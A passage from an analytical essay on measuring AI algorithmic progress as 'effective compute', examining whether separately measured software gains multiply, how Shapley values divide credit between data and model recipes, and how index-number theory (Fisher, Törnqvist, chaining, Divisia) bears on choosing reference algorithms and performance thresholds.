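where I is the interaction between them. Multiplying the separate gains gives the right answer only if I is zero. If I is negative, the improvements overlap, as two cures for the same problem would. If it is positive, each makes the other more valuable. With a longer list, the interactions among all the improvements have to vanish or cancel out.

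This condition is only about the software, unlike separability, which is about how software trades off against compute. A finished model whose parts interact strongly can still have a well-defined effective compute, but nobody can calculate it from gains measured one by one.

Gains always multiply when each improvement is measured against the one before it. Suppose an old method needs 60 units of compute to reach a certain score, a better one needs 30, and a third, built on the second, needs 10. The gains of 2× and 3× multiply to 6× because the second gain is measured from where the first ended. Researchers only have to assume that gains multiply when they measure every improvement from the same starting point, or remove improvements one at a time from a finished model.

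Gundlach and colleagues attribute the assumption partly to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which estimated compute-equivalent gains for techniques applied after training. But Davidson and colleagues left open how much these techniques would achieve in combination, and they measured the gains on particular tests. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator gave a gain of more than 20× on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, and letting a model look up similar passages gave a gain of more than 43× on one text-prediction dataset. Multiplying the two gives 860×, which doesn't describe the gain on either kind of test.

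### Four changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separate gains can be multiplied together, using the four changes that separate their older-style transformer from the modern one. On their own, the new activation function, the new way of marking word order and the new learning-rate schedule each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The largest separate gain came from changes to normalisation, the step that keeps signals in a steady range. Normalising before each layer's main computation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and a simpler formula reduced it by a further factor of 1.09. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain from all four changes together was only 1.33×. For the whole route from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain was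 7.9×.

The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured the step from the LSTM to the older transformer as a whole and found a gain of about 6×. The predicted 21.7× is that gain multiplied by the same 3.55×, so the prediction is again too high by a factor of about 2.7, and the error comes from the same four changes.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the result with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Someone who replaced one part at a time would therefore overestimate how much each had contributed to progress. Optimisers are a real example of parts that need to match. Adam saves compute in training transformers, but the builders of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimisers.

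Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", but if their explanation is right, the improvements reinforce each other. For example, two changes might each reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 when added alone to an old model, and by a factor of 4 together. Multiplying the two separate savings predicts 2.25×, which is too low. Removing either change from the new model raises the compute needed by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7, and multiplying the two increases predicts about 7×, which is too high. The combined gain can therefore exceed the product of the separate gains or fall short of it, depending on whether the researcher starts from the old model or the new one.

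The size of the shortfall is also in doubt, because the separate and combined gains come from different measurements. For the separate gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models on 20 tokens per parameter and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The combined gains come from the scaling curves, which were fitted to models trained on 40 tokens per parameter. A transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the curves were fitted only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, so the combined gains depend on extrapolating the curves tenfold below that range. Recalculating the 1.33× from the published coefficients gives about 1.0×, because this far outside the fitted range even rounding the exponents to three decimal places changes the result.

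In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues also calculate the combined gains from individual training curves, which is closer to how they measured the separate gains. By this method, the four transformer changes together save a factor of 2.7, and all the changes from the LSTM onward save a factor of 5.9. The 2.7× saving is below the predicted 3.55× by a factor of 1.3, which is a modest discrepancy for an experiment at one small scale with only a few learning rates tried for each change.

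### Testing more combinations

A better test would train many combinations of the same improvements. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five changes to a language model of 51 million parameters. Each change could be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16 of them twice each, from different random starting points and on different stretches of the same web text. Each run used about 300 million tokens.

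The largest gain came from replacing parts of the network with experts, which lowered the average loss by 0.098. A newer optimiser called Muon lowered it by 0.051. Transformers use attention to relate tokens to one another. Replacing it in six of the eight layers with a form of memory that needs less compute lowered the loss by 0.037. Extra normalisation lowered it by 0.019. The last change, a gate that controls the output of attention, had almost no effect on average. The version with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 in both sets of runs.

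Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly add up, with small interactions that recur when the runs are repeated. The largest interaction changes the benefit of one improvement by about 0.024 when another is switched on. Muon and the more efficient memory seem to overlap a little, while experts and extra normalisation seem to reinforce each other. These interactions are small next to the gain from experts, but larger than the whole gain from extra normalisation. When Sengupta added the gate alone to the original model, the loss fell by 0.019, so a developer who tested it only there would have rated it about as highly as the extra normalisation.

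These results are for loss, whereas the assumption is that gains multiply in compute. If every scaling curve is a power law with the same exponent and floor, gains that multiply in compute each cut the loss above the floor by a fixed percentage. Adding cuts of a few per cent gives almost the same result as multiplying them. With a floor near 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used for other web text, the difference between adding and multiplying the two largest gains would be about 0.0025, a tenth of the largest interaction. Sengupta's result is therefore reasonable evidence that these gains nearly multiply at this one scale.

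Training only half the combinations means the design can't distinguish some interactions between two changes from interactions among the other three. The version with experts also has about three times as many total parameters, so its advantage may come partly from its extra capacity.

Random starting values can also create an apparent interaction. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment on whether removing part of the attention mechanism changes the benefit of a data treatment. Both versions of the network used the same random seed, but 53 of their 140 shared parameter blocks started with different values. Copying the starting values from one version to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

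### Data against model design

In September 2026, two researchers compared the gains from better training data with those from better model recipes, meaning the architecture, optimiser and training settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a small collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

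They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best network size at each. Loss on each model's own kind of text would not have been comparable across datasets, so they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

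To see whether the gains were independent, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then fitted a model in which every recipe and every dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score. This model explained 88% of the variance in scores, and interactions and noise account for the rest. They concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

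Their measurement of the joint gain doesn't fit this conclusion well. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 44. They note that the joint rate is not the product of the separate rates but don't discuss the gap.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The published range for the joint rate, plus or minus one standard deviation, compounds to between 11× and 20× over six years. Even at the bottom of their ranges, the separate rates give a product of about 26×. The smallest training budget was also low enough to detect a saving of 44×. But the two researchers warn that their error bars for recipes are too narrow, because they tuned little besides the learning rate.

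The interpretation of the gap depends on which recipe they used when measuring the gain from better data, and which data they used when measuring the gain from better recipes. Their description of the method doesn't specify this. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, then the gains overlap, and their product overstates the joint effect by a factor of three. If they measured each gain with the 2025 version of the other already in place, the same numbers imply that each improvement makes the other more valuable. Starting from 2019, better data alone would then save only about 4× and better recipes alone 1.25×.

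They may also have measured one gain from the 2019 baseline and the other with the first 2025 improvement already in place. The second step would then start where the first ended, so at any one score the two gains would have to multiply to the joint gain. The gap would have to come from noise or from comparing models at different scores.

### Why additive scores are not enough

Gains that add up in a benchmark score may not multiply in compute, because the compute saving also depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. Suppose that, at a fixed compute budget, better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. To find the compute saving, we reduce the improved model's budget until its score falls back to the old level. If each tenfold cut lowers the score by 6 points, the saving is 10× from the data, about 3.2× from the recipe, and about 32× from both, which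 is the product of the separate savings. But if the model with both improvements loses 9 points per tenfold cut, the joint saving is only 10×.

Explaining 88% of the variance is also a weaker result than it sounds. Suppose the gains at the four corners of the grid, relative to 2019, are 1× for the old combination, 12× for new data alone, 3.7× for the new recipe alone and 15× for both. An additive model of the logarithms of these gains explains 94% of their variance, even though multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by a factor of three. Most of the variance arises because both improvements help at all, so the model can explain a high percentage of it even when the interaction is large enough to matter to a forecast.

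### Dividing the credit

If gains interact, the credit for each one depends on the order in which we count them. We again assume that both separate gains in the 2025 comparison start from the 2019 baseline. If we count recipes first, they account for their full 3.7×, and data accounts for the remaining 15/3.7, or about 4×. If we count data first, it accounts for 12×, which leaves 1.25× for recipes.

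One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of cooperating players, and the results are known as Shapley values. With two factors there are only two orders, and because these gains multiply, the average is taken over their logarithms:

data: √(12.0 × 4.05) ≈ 7.0×

recipes: √(3.7 × 1.25) ≈ 2.15×

| Order of counting | Data | Recipes | Data's share of the joint gain (log scale) |
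|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipes first | 4.05× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0× | 2.15× | 72% |

The averages multiply to 15×, so the credits now account for the whole joint gain without counting any of it twice. The credits would be the same if the separate gains had been measured with the 2025 counterpart in place, because that only swaps the two orders.

The two researchers' headline result is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Shapley averaging can't be used to check this ratio, because with two factors it divides the excess in the product equally between them and leaves the ratio unchanged. Depending on the order in which the gains are counted, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 9.6.

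Giving both orders equal weight is a convention, and so is treating "data" as one contributor. Suppose we split it into larger datasets and better filtering, and either one alone would reduce the gain from recipes to 1.25×. Recipes would then come first in only a third of the orders instead of half, and their average gain would fall from 2.15× to 1.8×. The experiments would be the same, but recipes would get less credit because we had divided the data improvements more finely.

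AI researchers were already using Shapley values for this kind of problem. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu noted that the credit given to software, compute and data depends on the order in which one replaces old values with new ones, so they averaged over all six orders. Software's share ranged from about 25% to 71%, depending on which two image classifiers they compared. They got similar results when they measured accuracy on a different scale.

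Ho and colleagues used the same method for language models in 2024, but applied it to the predicted fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with loss. They divided this fall between larger networks, more data, and more efficient use of each. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, they attributed 81% of the fall to scale and 19% to efficiency. Like their doubling times, the split doesn't separate better data from better algorithms.

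The share credited to software depends on the unit as well as the order. Across all the pairs of models that Ho and colleagues compared, efficiency accounted for 5% to 40% of the fall in perplexity. Over their 2014 to 2023 trend, software accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Shapley values also depend on the statistical model behind them. For the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer, Ho and colleagues attribute 79% of the gain to the larger number of parameters and 21% to efficiency. The model they used for this calculation has no separate term for architecture, so it can't directly measure how much the transformer's design contributed.

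## How index numbers combine unlike quantities

Statistical offices combine unlike quantities whenever they publish a figure for economic growth. An economy produces haircuts, steel and laptops, which share no physical unit, so statisticians weight each quantity by its price. Prices change over time, so the result, called an index number, depends on which period's prices they use. Economists have argued about the best formula since the early nineteenth century, and the theory they developed is a natural standard for judging effective compute.

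### Old prices or new ones

Suppose a company buys computers and desks. In the first year a computer costs 10 and a desk costs 1, and the company buys 1 computer and 10 desks. In the second year a computer costs 2 and a desk still costs 1, and the company buys 10 computers and 12 desks. Its computer purchases have grown by a factor of 10 and its desk purchases by a factor of 1.2, and we want one figure for their combined growth.

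Let p⁰ and q⁰ be the prices and quantities of the first year, p¹ and q¹ those of the second, and p·q the cost of buying quantities q at prices p. The four main quantity indexes are

Laspeyres: p⁰·q¹ / p⁰·q⁰ = 112/20 = 5.6

Paasche: p¹·q¹ / p¹·q⁰ = 32/12 ≈ 2.67

Fisher: √(Laspeyres × Paasche) ≈ 3.86

Törnqvist: exp[Σ ½(sᵢ⁰ + sᵢ¹) · ln(qᵢ¹/qᵢ⁰)] ≈ 3.95

where sᵢ is the share of spending that goes to item i. Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche published their formulas in the 1870s. Erwin Diewert, who led the drafting of the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), notes in *Basic Index Number Theory* (2021) that Moritz Drobisch had stated both slightly earlier. Irving Fisher, who is not the Franklin Fisher of the aggregation theorems, chose his "ideal" index in 1922 from a list of 126 formulas, by the count in *Reliability of Ideal Indexes* (2022).

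The Laspeyres index uses the old prices, at which a computer is worth ten desks, and the Paasche index uses the new prices, at which it is worth two. Both are weighted averages of the same growth factors, 10 and 1.2. The one computer bought in the first year makes up half the cost of that year's purchases at the old prices and a sixth at the new prices, so its growth gets a weight of one half in the Laspeyres index and one sixth in the Paasche index.

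The two indexes would be equal if all prices had changed in the same proportion. When relative prices change, the index that uses old prices usually shows more growth, because people buy more of what has become cheaper. The fastest-growing items then tend to be those that used to be relatively expensive, and old prices give them a larger weight than new prices do.

Computers are the standard historical case, since their prices fell for decades while sales grew. If a statistical office keeps valuing computers at a fixed year's prices, it overstates growth more and more as those prices get older. This was a major reason the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, switched its main growth figures in 1996 from fixed-price weights to a Fisher index with weights that change every year.

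The choice of quantity index also determines the measured change in prices. The company's spending rose from 20 to 32, a factor of 1.6. If its purchases grew by a factor of 5.6, prices must have fallen by 71%, but if they grew by a factor of 2.67, prices fell by only 40%.

### Tests for a good formula

One way to choose a formula is to list the properties that a good index should have. One such property, time reversal, is that measuring from the second year back to the first gives the reciprocal of the original answer. The Laspeyres index lacks this property. When it is measured backwards, the second year becomes the base and supplies the prices, so the index is 12/32, or 0.375. Multiplying 5.6 by 0.375 gives 2.1, but going forward a year and back should give 1. The Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson was so upset by failures of this kind that in 1896 he proposed giving up index numbers altogether.

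If we swap the prices and quantities in a quantity formula, we get a price formula. The factor reversal test requires the results of the two formulas to multiply to the change in spending. Spending here changed by a factor of 1.6, but the Laspeyres formula gives 5.6 × 0.6 = 3.36. The Fisher formula gives exactly 1.6, and the Törnqvist formula is off by only 0.03%. Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy argued in 1974 that the test is too strict. They agreed that the price and quantity indexes must multiply to the change in spending, but saw no need for them to share a formula.

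*Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) lists 21 tests, including these two, and reports that only the Fisher index passes them all. The Fisher index and the other three formulas all fail a further test, circularity, which requires growth from year 0 to year 2 to equal growth from year 0 to year 1 multiplied by growth from year 1 to year 2.

No formula can pass the circularity test and two other tests that seem reasonable. One requires the index to equal 1 if no quantity has changed, even if prices have. The other requires it to equal the ratio of new to old total spending if no price has changed. We can show the conflict by adapting Diewert and Shimizu's proof for price indexes.

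Suppose quantities stay the same from year 1 to year 2 while prices change. The index for that step must be 1, so by circularity the index from year 0 to year 2 equals the index from year 0 to year 1. The final year's prices therefore don't affect the index. By the same argument, the first year's prices don't either, so the index can depend only on quantities. But when prices are constant, the index must equal the change in spending. If the company's quantities change as before, spending rises by a factor of 5.6 with prices constant at (10, 1) and by a factor of 2.67 with prices constant at (2, 1), so the index would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible.

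Irving Fisher was willing to give up the circularity test because he saw that only formulas with constant weights could pass it, and he thought that comparing 1913 with 1914 required different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915. Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, concluded that index-number theory had no consistent set of rules for choosing a formula, and that at least two of the standard rules conflicted with economic theory. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, finds that quantity indexes proposed by the economist O'Donnell, who also starts from tests, can deal better with products that appear or disappear.

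### Exact and superlative indexes

The proof above allows any quantities to occur with any prices, but real buyers choose quantities in response to prices. The economic approach builds on this. Suppose a firm with production function f always buys the cheapest inputs q for its level of output. The true quantity index is then f(q¹)/f(q⁰), the growth in what the inputs can produce. For a household, f measures utility, or how well off its purchases make it. An index formula is exact for f if it always equals this ratio for a buyer who minimises cost.

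Suppose, for example, that the company's production function is

f(x, y) = √(10x² + 24.4xy + 0.1y²)

where x is the number of computers and y the number of desks. To minimise cost, the company must buy inputs in amounts that make the ratio of their marginal products (the extra output from a little more of each) equal to the ratio of their prices. For this function the ratio is 10 to 1 at the first year's purchases and 2 to 1 at the second year's, so the company would have bought exactly what it did. Its output rises from 16.2 to 62.8, a factor of 3.86. The Fisher index gives the same answer, although we calculated it without knowing the function.

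The agreement is exact for every function of this type. Let f(q) = √(qᵀAq), where A is a symmetric table of coefficients and qᵀAq is the sum of all the products aᵢₖqᵢqₖ. Minimising cost then implies that

p / (p·q) = Aq / f(q)²

Using this for both years gives

Laspeyres = q¹ᵀAq⁰ / f(q⁰)²

1/Paasche = q⁰ᵀAq¹ / f(q¹)²

The two numerators are equal because A is symmetric. Dividing the first line by the second gives Laspeyres × Paasche = [f(q¹)/f(q⁰)]². The Fisher index is the square root of this product. The Soviet economists Konüs and Byushgens noticed the connection in 1926.

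The function is useful because it is flexible, meaning that with suitable coefficients it can match the value, slopes and curvature of any smooth function with constant returns to scale at a chosen point. Diewert's *Exact and superlative index numbers* (1976) calls an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function. The Törnqvist index is superlative too, because it is exact for the translog function, which is quadratic in logarithms. With a superlative index, statisticians can allow for substitution between goods without estimating the coefficients in the table A, which would have about 500,000 separate ones for 1,000 goods.

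Flexibility guarantees a good match only near the chosen point, however, and a large change in relative prices can take buyers far from it. The superlative class also contains infinitely many formulas, as Barnett points out. One family has a free parameter r:

[Σ sᵢ⁰ (qᵢ¹/qᵢ⁰)^(r/2)]^(1/r) × [Σ sᵢ¹ (qᵢ¹/qᵢ⁰)^(−r/2)]^(−1/r)

Setting r = 2 gives the Fisher index, and letting r approach zero gives the Törnqvist. For the company, r = 10 gives 3.57, about 10% below the Törnqvist figure. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes are almost equal when prices and quantities change only a little, so the choice between them seldom matters in ordinary statistics.

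### What homotheticity adds

Our production function is also homothetic. If preferences or technology are homothetic, a buyer who faces the same prices with a larger budget buys more of everything in the same proportions. We can then rescale f so that f(λq) = λf(q) for every positive λ, which means that doubling all quantities doubles f.

Samuelson and Swamy's 1974 survey, *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, showed that a single price index for every standard of living exists only if preferences are homothetic. The same holds for a quantity index that doesn't depend on the prices used as a reference. For example, suppose poor households spend 80% of their budget on food, rich ones spend 20%, and the price of food doubles. If nobody changes what they buy, the cost of living rises by 80% for the poor and by 20% for the rich.

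If the production function is homothetic, the true quantity index must also lie between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. For our company, that means between 2.67 and 5.6, whatever the function's other details. Without homotheticity, the two indexes bound different versions of the true index, each from one side only.

The assumption is false for households. It implies that a family whose income rises by 10% buys 10% more of everything. Diewert (2021) notes in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* that the evidence contradicts this, but thinks the assumption is probably an acceptable approximation within narrow groups of goods.

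If preferences are translog but not homothetic, the Törnqvist price index still equals the change in the cost of living, but only at a standard of living midway between those of the two years. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, found a similar result for production. They used Malmquist indexes, which compare two sets of inputs by how far a firm could scale each down and still produce a given output. For translog technologies, the Törnqvist input index is the mean of two Malmquist indexes, even without constant returns to scale.

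### Chaining and chain drift

Statisticians can narrow the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche by measuring growth in short steps and multiplying the results, which they call chaining. Suppose we add a middle year to the company example, when a computer cost 4 and a desk 1, and the company bought 3 computers and 11 desks. The chained Laspeyres index is then 4.63 instead of 5.6, and the chained Paasche index is 3.09 instead of 2.67. The Fisher index also changes, from 3.86 to 3.79, because it fails circularity.

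In *Basic Index Number Theory*, Diewert recommends chaining when neighbouring periods resemble each other more than distant ones do. That is usually true of products like computers, whose prices and quantities follow steady trends. When prices go up and down, chaining can produce large errors.

Diewert and Shimizu illustrate this with two products. One sells 100 units at a price of 1 in every period. The other goes on sale at half price in the second period, and shoppers stock up. Similar jumps in sales happen in practice. Sales of a detergent in the Netherlands once rose about a thousandfold when its price was halved. The table shows the second product and the price indexes for both products together.

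| Period | Price | Units sold | Fisher, compared directly with period 1 | Fisher, chained | Laspeyres, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 |

By the fourth period, every price and quantity has returned to its starting value, but the chained Laspeyres index shows inflation of 87% and the chained Fisher index shows a price fall of 2%. This error, called chain drift, arises because shoppers are still stocked up when the sale ends. They buy 1 unit in the third period instead of the usual 10, so the change in the index when the sale ends doesn't cancel the change when it began. Purchases return to 10 in the fourth period, but the index stays the same because prices do.

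A 2% error matters because it can recur with every sale. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) reports that drift appears quite severe in a Fisher index chained monthly.

Statisticians can avoid drift by comparing many periods at once. In the GEKS method, they calculate Fisher indexes with each period in turn as the base and take the geometric mean of the results. The answers satisfy circularity within the chosen set of periods. But they depend on every period in the set, so adding a month of data can change the comparison between two earlier months. The comparison between two distant periods also becomes unreliable if few products are on sale in both.

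### The Divisia index

If we make the steps of a chain shorter and shorter, we approach the index that François Divisia proposed in the 1920s. At every moment, the growth rate of the Divisia quantity index is the average growth rate of the individual quantities, weighted by their current shares of spending:

d ln Q = Σ sᵢ · d ln qᵢ

Adding up these growth rates over time gives the total change. The weights are always up to date, so there is no need to choose between old and new prices. But the total may depend on the path that prices and quantities took between the first date and the last.

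Suppose a product's quantity doubles while its price adjusts to keep its share of spending at 80%. The index rises by a factor of 2^0.8. Prices then change so that the share falls to 20%, and the quantity halves while the share stays there. The index falls by a factor of only 2^0.2. When prices return to their starting values, the quantities are also the same as at the beginning, but the index is 52% higher.

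Charles Hulten showed in *Divisia Index Numbers* (1973) when this can't happen. Suppose the quantities in the index have an aggregate f with constant returns to scale, and prices are proportional to marginal products. If fᵢ is the marginal product of input i, its share of spending is qᵢfᵢ/f, and

Σ sᵢ · d ln qᵢ = Σ fᵢ · dqᵢ / f = d ln f

The total change in the index is therefore ln f at the end minus ln f at the start, whatever the path between them. Conversely, if the path never matters, such an aggregate must exist. So the Divisia index still needs Leontief's condition. Continuously updating the weights won't create an aggregate that is independent of everything outside the group if the inputs don't have one.

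In the looping example, the same quantities appear at very different relative prices. No buyer with a fixed, smooth production function would choose them at both sets of prices, so something besides prices must have changed, such as technology or tastes.

### Better products and new ones

All of these formulas assume that the products stay the same. The simplest way to handle changing products is to compare only models on sale in both periods, which statisticians call the matched-model method. It works well if competition forces the price of an old model down as soon as a better one appears. If the better model replaces the old one at the same price, the method misses the improvement.

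These omissions can be large. Hulten cites a 1996 commission that estimated that missed quality improvements made US consumer price inflation look 0.6 percentage points a year too high, and growth in quantities correspondingly too low. William Nordhaus studied the history of lighting and concluded that official price and output data "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history".

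Hedonic regression estimates the value of quality from the prices of different models. A simple version for computers is

ln(price) = time effect + β · ln(memory) + error

with further terms for speed, screen size and so on. Suppose that among computers sold at the same time, those with twice the memory cost 20% more. If this year's model has twice the memory of last year's and costs the same, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by a factor of 1.2, or about 17%. The method requires that buyers care about the listed characteristics and that the regression leaves out nothing important.

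A common variant gives each model a single quality number instead of listing its characteristics. Diewert and Shimizu show that the basic form of this variant implicitly assumes that models are perfect substitutes. This means one unit of a better model must always be worth the same number of units of a worse one, as in Franklin Fisher's condition for machines.

A completely new product has no earlier price. In 1940, John Hicks proposed that economists use its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. They can then treat the product as if it had been on sale earlier at that price, with sales of zero, and calculate an index in the usual way.

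Suppose a household buys 100 units of an old product at a price of 1 in both years, and in the second year it also buys 60 units of a new product at a price of 4. The matched-model method shows no change in prices. If the new product's first-year price is set at a reservation price of 10, the Laspeyres price index is still 1, because the household bought none of the new product that year. The Paasche price index is 340/700, or 0.49, and the Fisher index shows a price fall of 30%. If the reservation price is 6 instead, the fall is only 14%. To choose between the two reservation prices, economists have to extrapolate the demand curve to a price at which nobody bought anything.

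## Effective compute judged as an index number

A statistician who builds an index has to choose a base period, a set of goods and their weights, and decide whether to compare distant years directly or through the years between them. Estimating effective compute involves similar choices. The reference algorithm corresponds to the base period, and changing it alone can change the estimate from rapid progress to none. Equal performance replaces market prices as the way to convert one kind of input into another.

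### Choosing the reference algorithm

If a statistical office changes an index's reference year from 2010 to 2020 and keeps the same weights, it divides every figure by the same number, so growth rates don't change. Ho and colleagues built this property into their 2024 model of language models. Changing the reference year rescales effective model size and effective data but doesn't change the growth rate of either. When the gains from improvements depend on scale, growth rates do depend on the reference year.

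Gundlach and colleagues demonstrate this with a sequence of models that are all modern transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Only the training compute grows from year to year. The models' CEG multiplier rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them widens with scale, but stays at 2× when measured against dense transformers. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the effective compute of these same models grows 6.7× a year with LSTMs as the baseline and 4.1× with dense transformers.

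The published scaling curves roughly reproduce the 63%. With compute growing 4.1× a year, they imply that the transformer's advantage grows by 48% or 73% a year, depending on which design's compute we hold fixed. The zero is less certain because it assumes mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage over dense ones. If that advantage grows by 15% with every tenfold increase in compute, as Krajewski and colleagues' curves imply, the growth rate against dense transformers is about 9% a year.

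*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point with a hypothetical example. Developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then build larger models until 2025 without improving the software. If the transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, an estimate that uses LSTMs as the reference shows software improving by almost 40% a year between 2018 and 2025.

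The choice of reference algorithm doesn't affect the ranking of models, as long as the reference keeps improving with compute and can match them all. A better model always has higher effective compute, because the reference needs more compute to match it. The choice affects only the measured distances between models, but these determine growth rates, which are what forecasters mostly want. A forecaster who wants to know how much next year's methods will add to today's should use today's methods as the reference, because progress can be rapid relative to a 2017 design even when there is none relative to a current one.

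### Chaining one method to the next

Statisticians often deal with an outdated base by chaining. For software, that would mean measuring each new method against the one it replaces, at the scale developers are using at the time, and multiplying the gains. The mixture-of-experts sequence would then show no software progress after its first year, which seems right, since nobody changed the method. The transformer's contribution would be its advantage at 2017 scale, about 77× by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Any later growth in that advantage would count as an effect of using more compute.

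However, the chained total depends on when developers made each switch. Suppose two developers both start with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and finish with a transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. Ann switches to transformers immediately and then scales up. Ben scales up his LSTM and switches at the end. On the scaling curves of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needs 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 540 times as much to match one trained with 10²⁰. The chained results are

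Ann: 15 × 10,000 = 150,000

Ben: 10,000 × 540 = 5,400,000

They started and finished with the same models, but Ben's effective compute has supposedly grown 36 times as much as Ann's.

We could instead measure each switch with the LSTM's compute held fixed, which gives gains of 7× and 93×. Taking the geometric mean of the two measurements, as Fisher's index does with the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, narrows the discrepancy to a factor of about 22. If Ben then scaled his transformer back down to 10¹⁶ FLOP and returned to LSTMs, he would have his original model again, but the index would be about 22 times its starting value.

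This is the problem Hulten found in the Divisia index, and here it disappears only if every gain is the same at every scale. In that case a fixed reference would give the same growth rates, so chaining would be unnecessary. Real developers don't go back to small LSTMs, so the drift won't be as easy to spot as it is when a supermarket sale ends. The chained figure will depend on how much hardware companies had bought by the time they adopted each new method.

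A chain also accumulates errors. If researchers tune each new method slightly better than the old one, so that every measured gain is 10% too high, multiplying twenty gains overstates the total by a factor of 6.7. There is some reason to expect this bias. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a very small gap between plain gradient descent and the Adam optimiser for training transformers, given the right settings. Researchers had long believed that plain gradient descent was inherently worse.

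Another option is to measure all progress at one fixed amount of compute. Forethought compares the two approaches, using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, software efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured with compute growing as it actually did, and about every 13 months when measured with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, and choosing another fixed level of compute would give a different rate.

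### Choosing what counts as equal performance

The CEG multiplier compares methods at equal performance, so whoever calculates it must choose a performance measure and a level. The level matters even when the measure is the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. Both figures are correct and come from the same pair of curves. Reporting the whole CEG function would avoid the choice, but most estimates are a single number.

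Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work, reports that estimates of the pace of progress in image classifiers can vary about tenfold depending on whether the performance threshold is easy or hard. An old method can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so better software seems to contribute little. But the old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, which makes software seem to explain nearly all the progress.

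The variation is greater for recent language models. Aaron Scher's estimate of 16× a year comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used a capability index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend at every fifth point on its scale. The compute needed to reach 45 points fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, while the compute needed to reach 50 fell by a factor of 2. Much of this difference must be noise, because the trend at 50 points rests on two models released five weeks apart.

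Different tests can also change the ranking of methods, which a different reference algorithm can't do. In the comparison of data and model recipes where better data saved a factor of 12 (Patel and Han 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*), one dataset, the Pile, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and Patel and Han suspect that little of this helps with the mostly multiple-choice questions in their test. They expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers. On those tests, the Pile could count as an improvement over OpenWebText.

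A broader test reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. The unit of such a scale is arbitrary, so they fixed it by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice doesn't affect the estimated gain of exp(0.297/0.168) a year, because stretching the scale would multiply both numbers in the fraction by the same factor.

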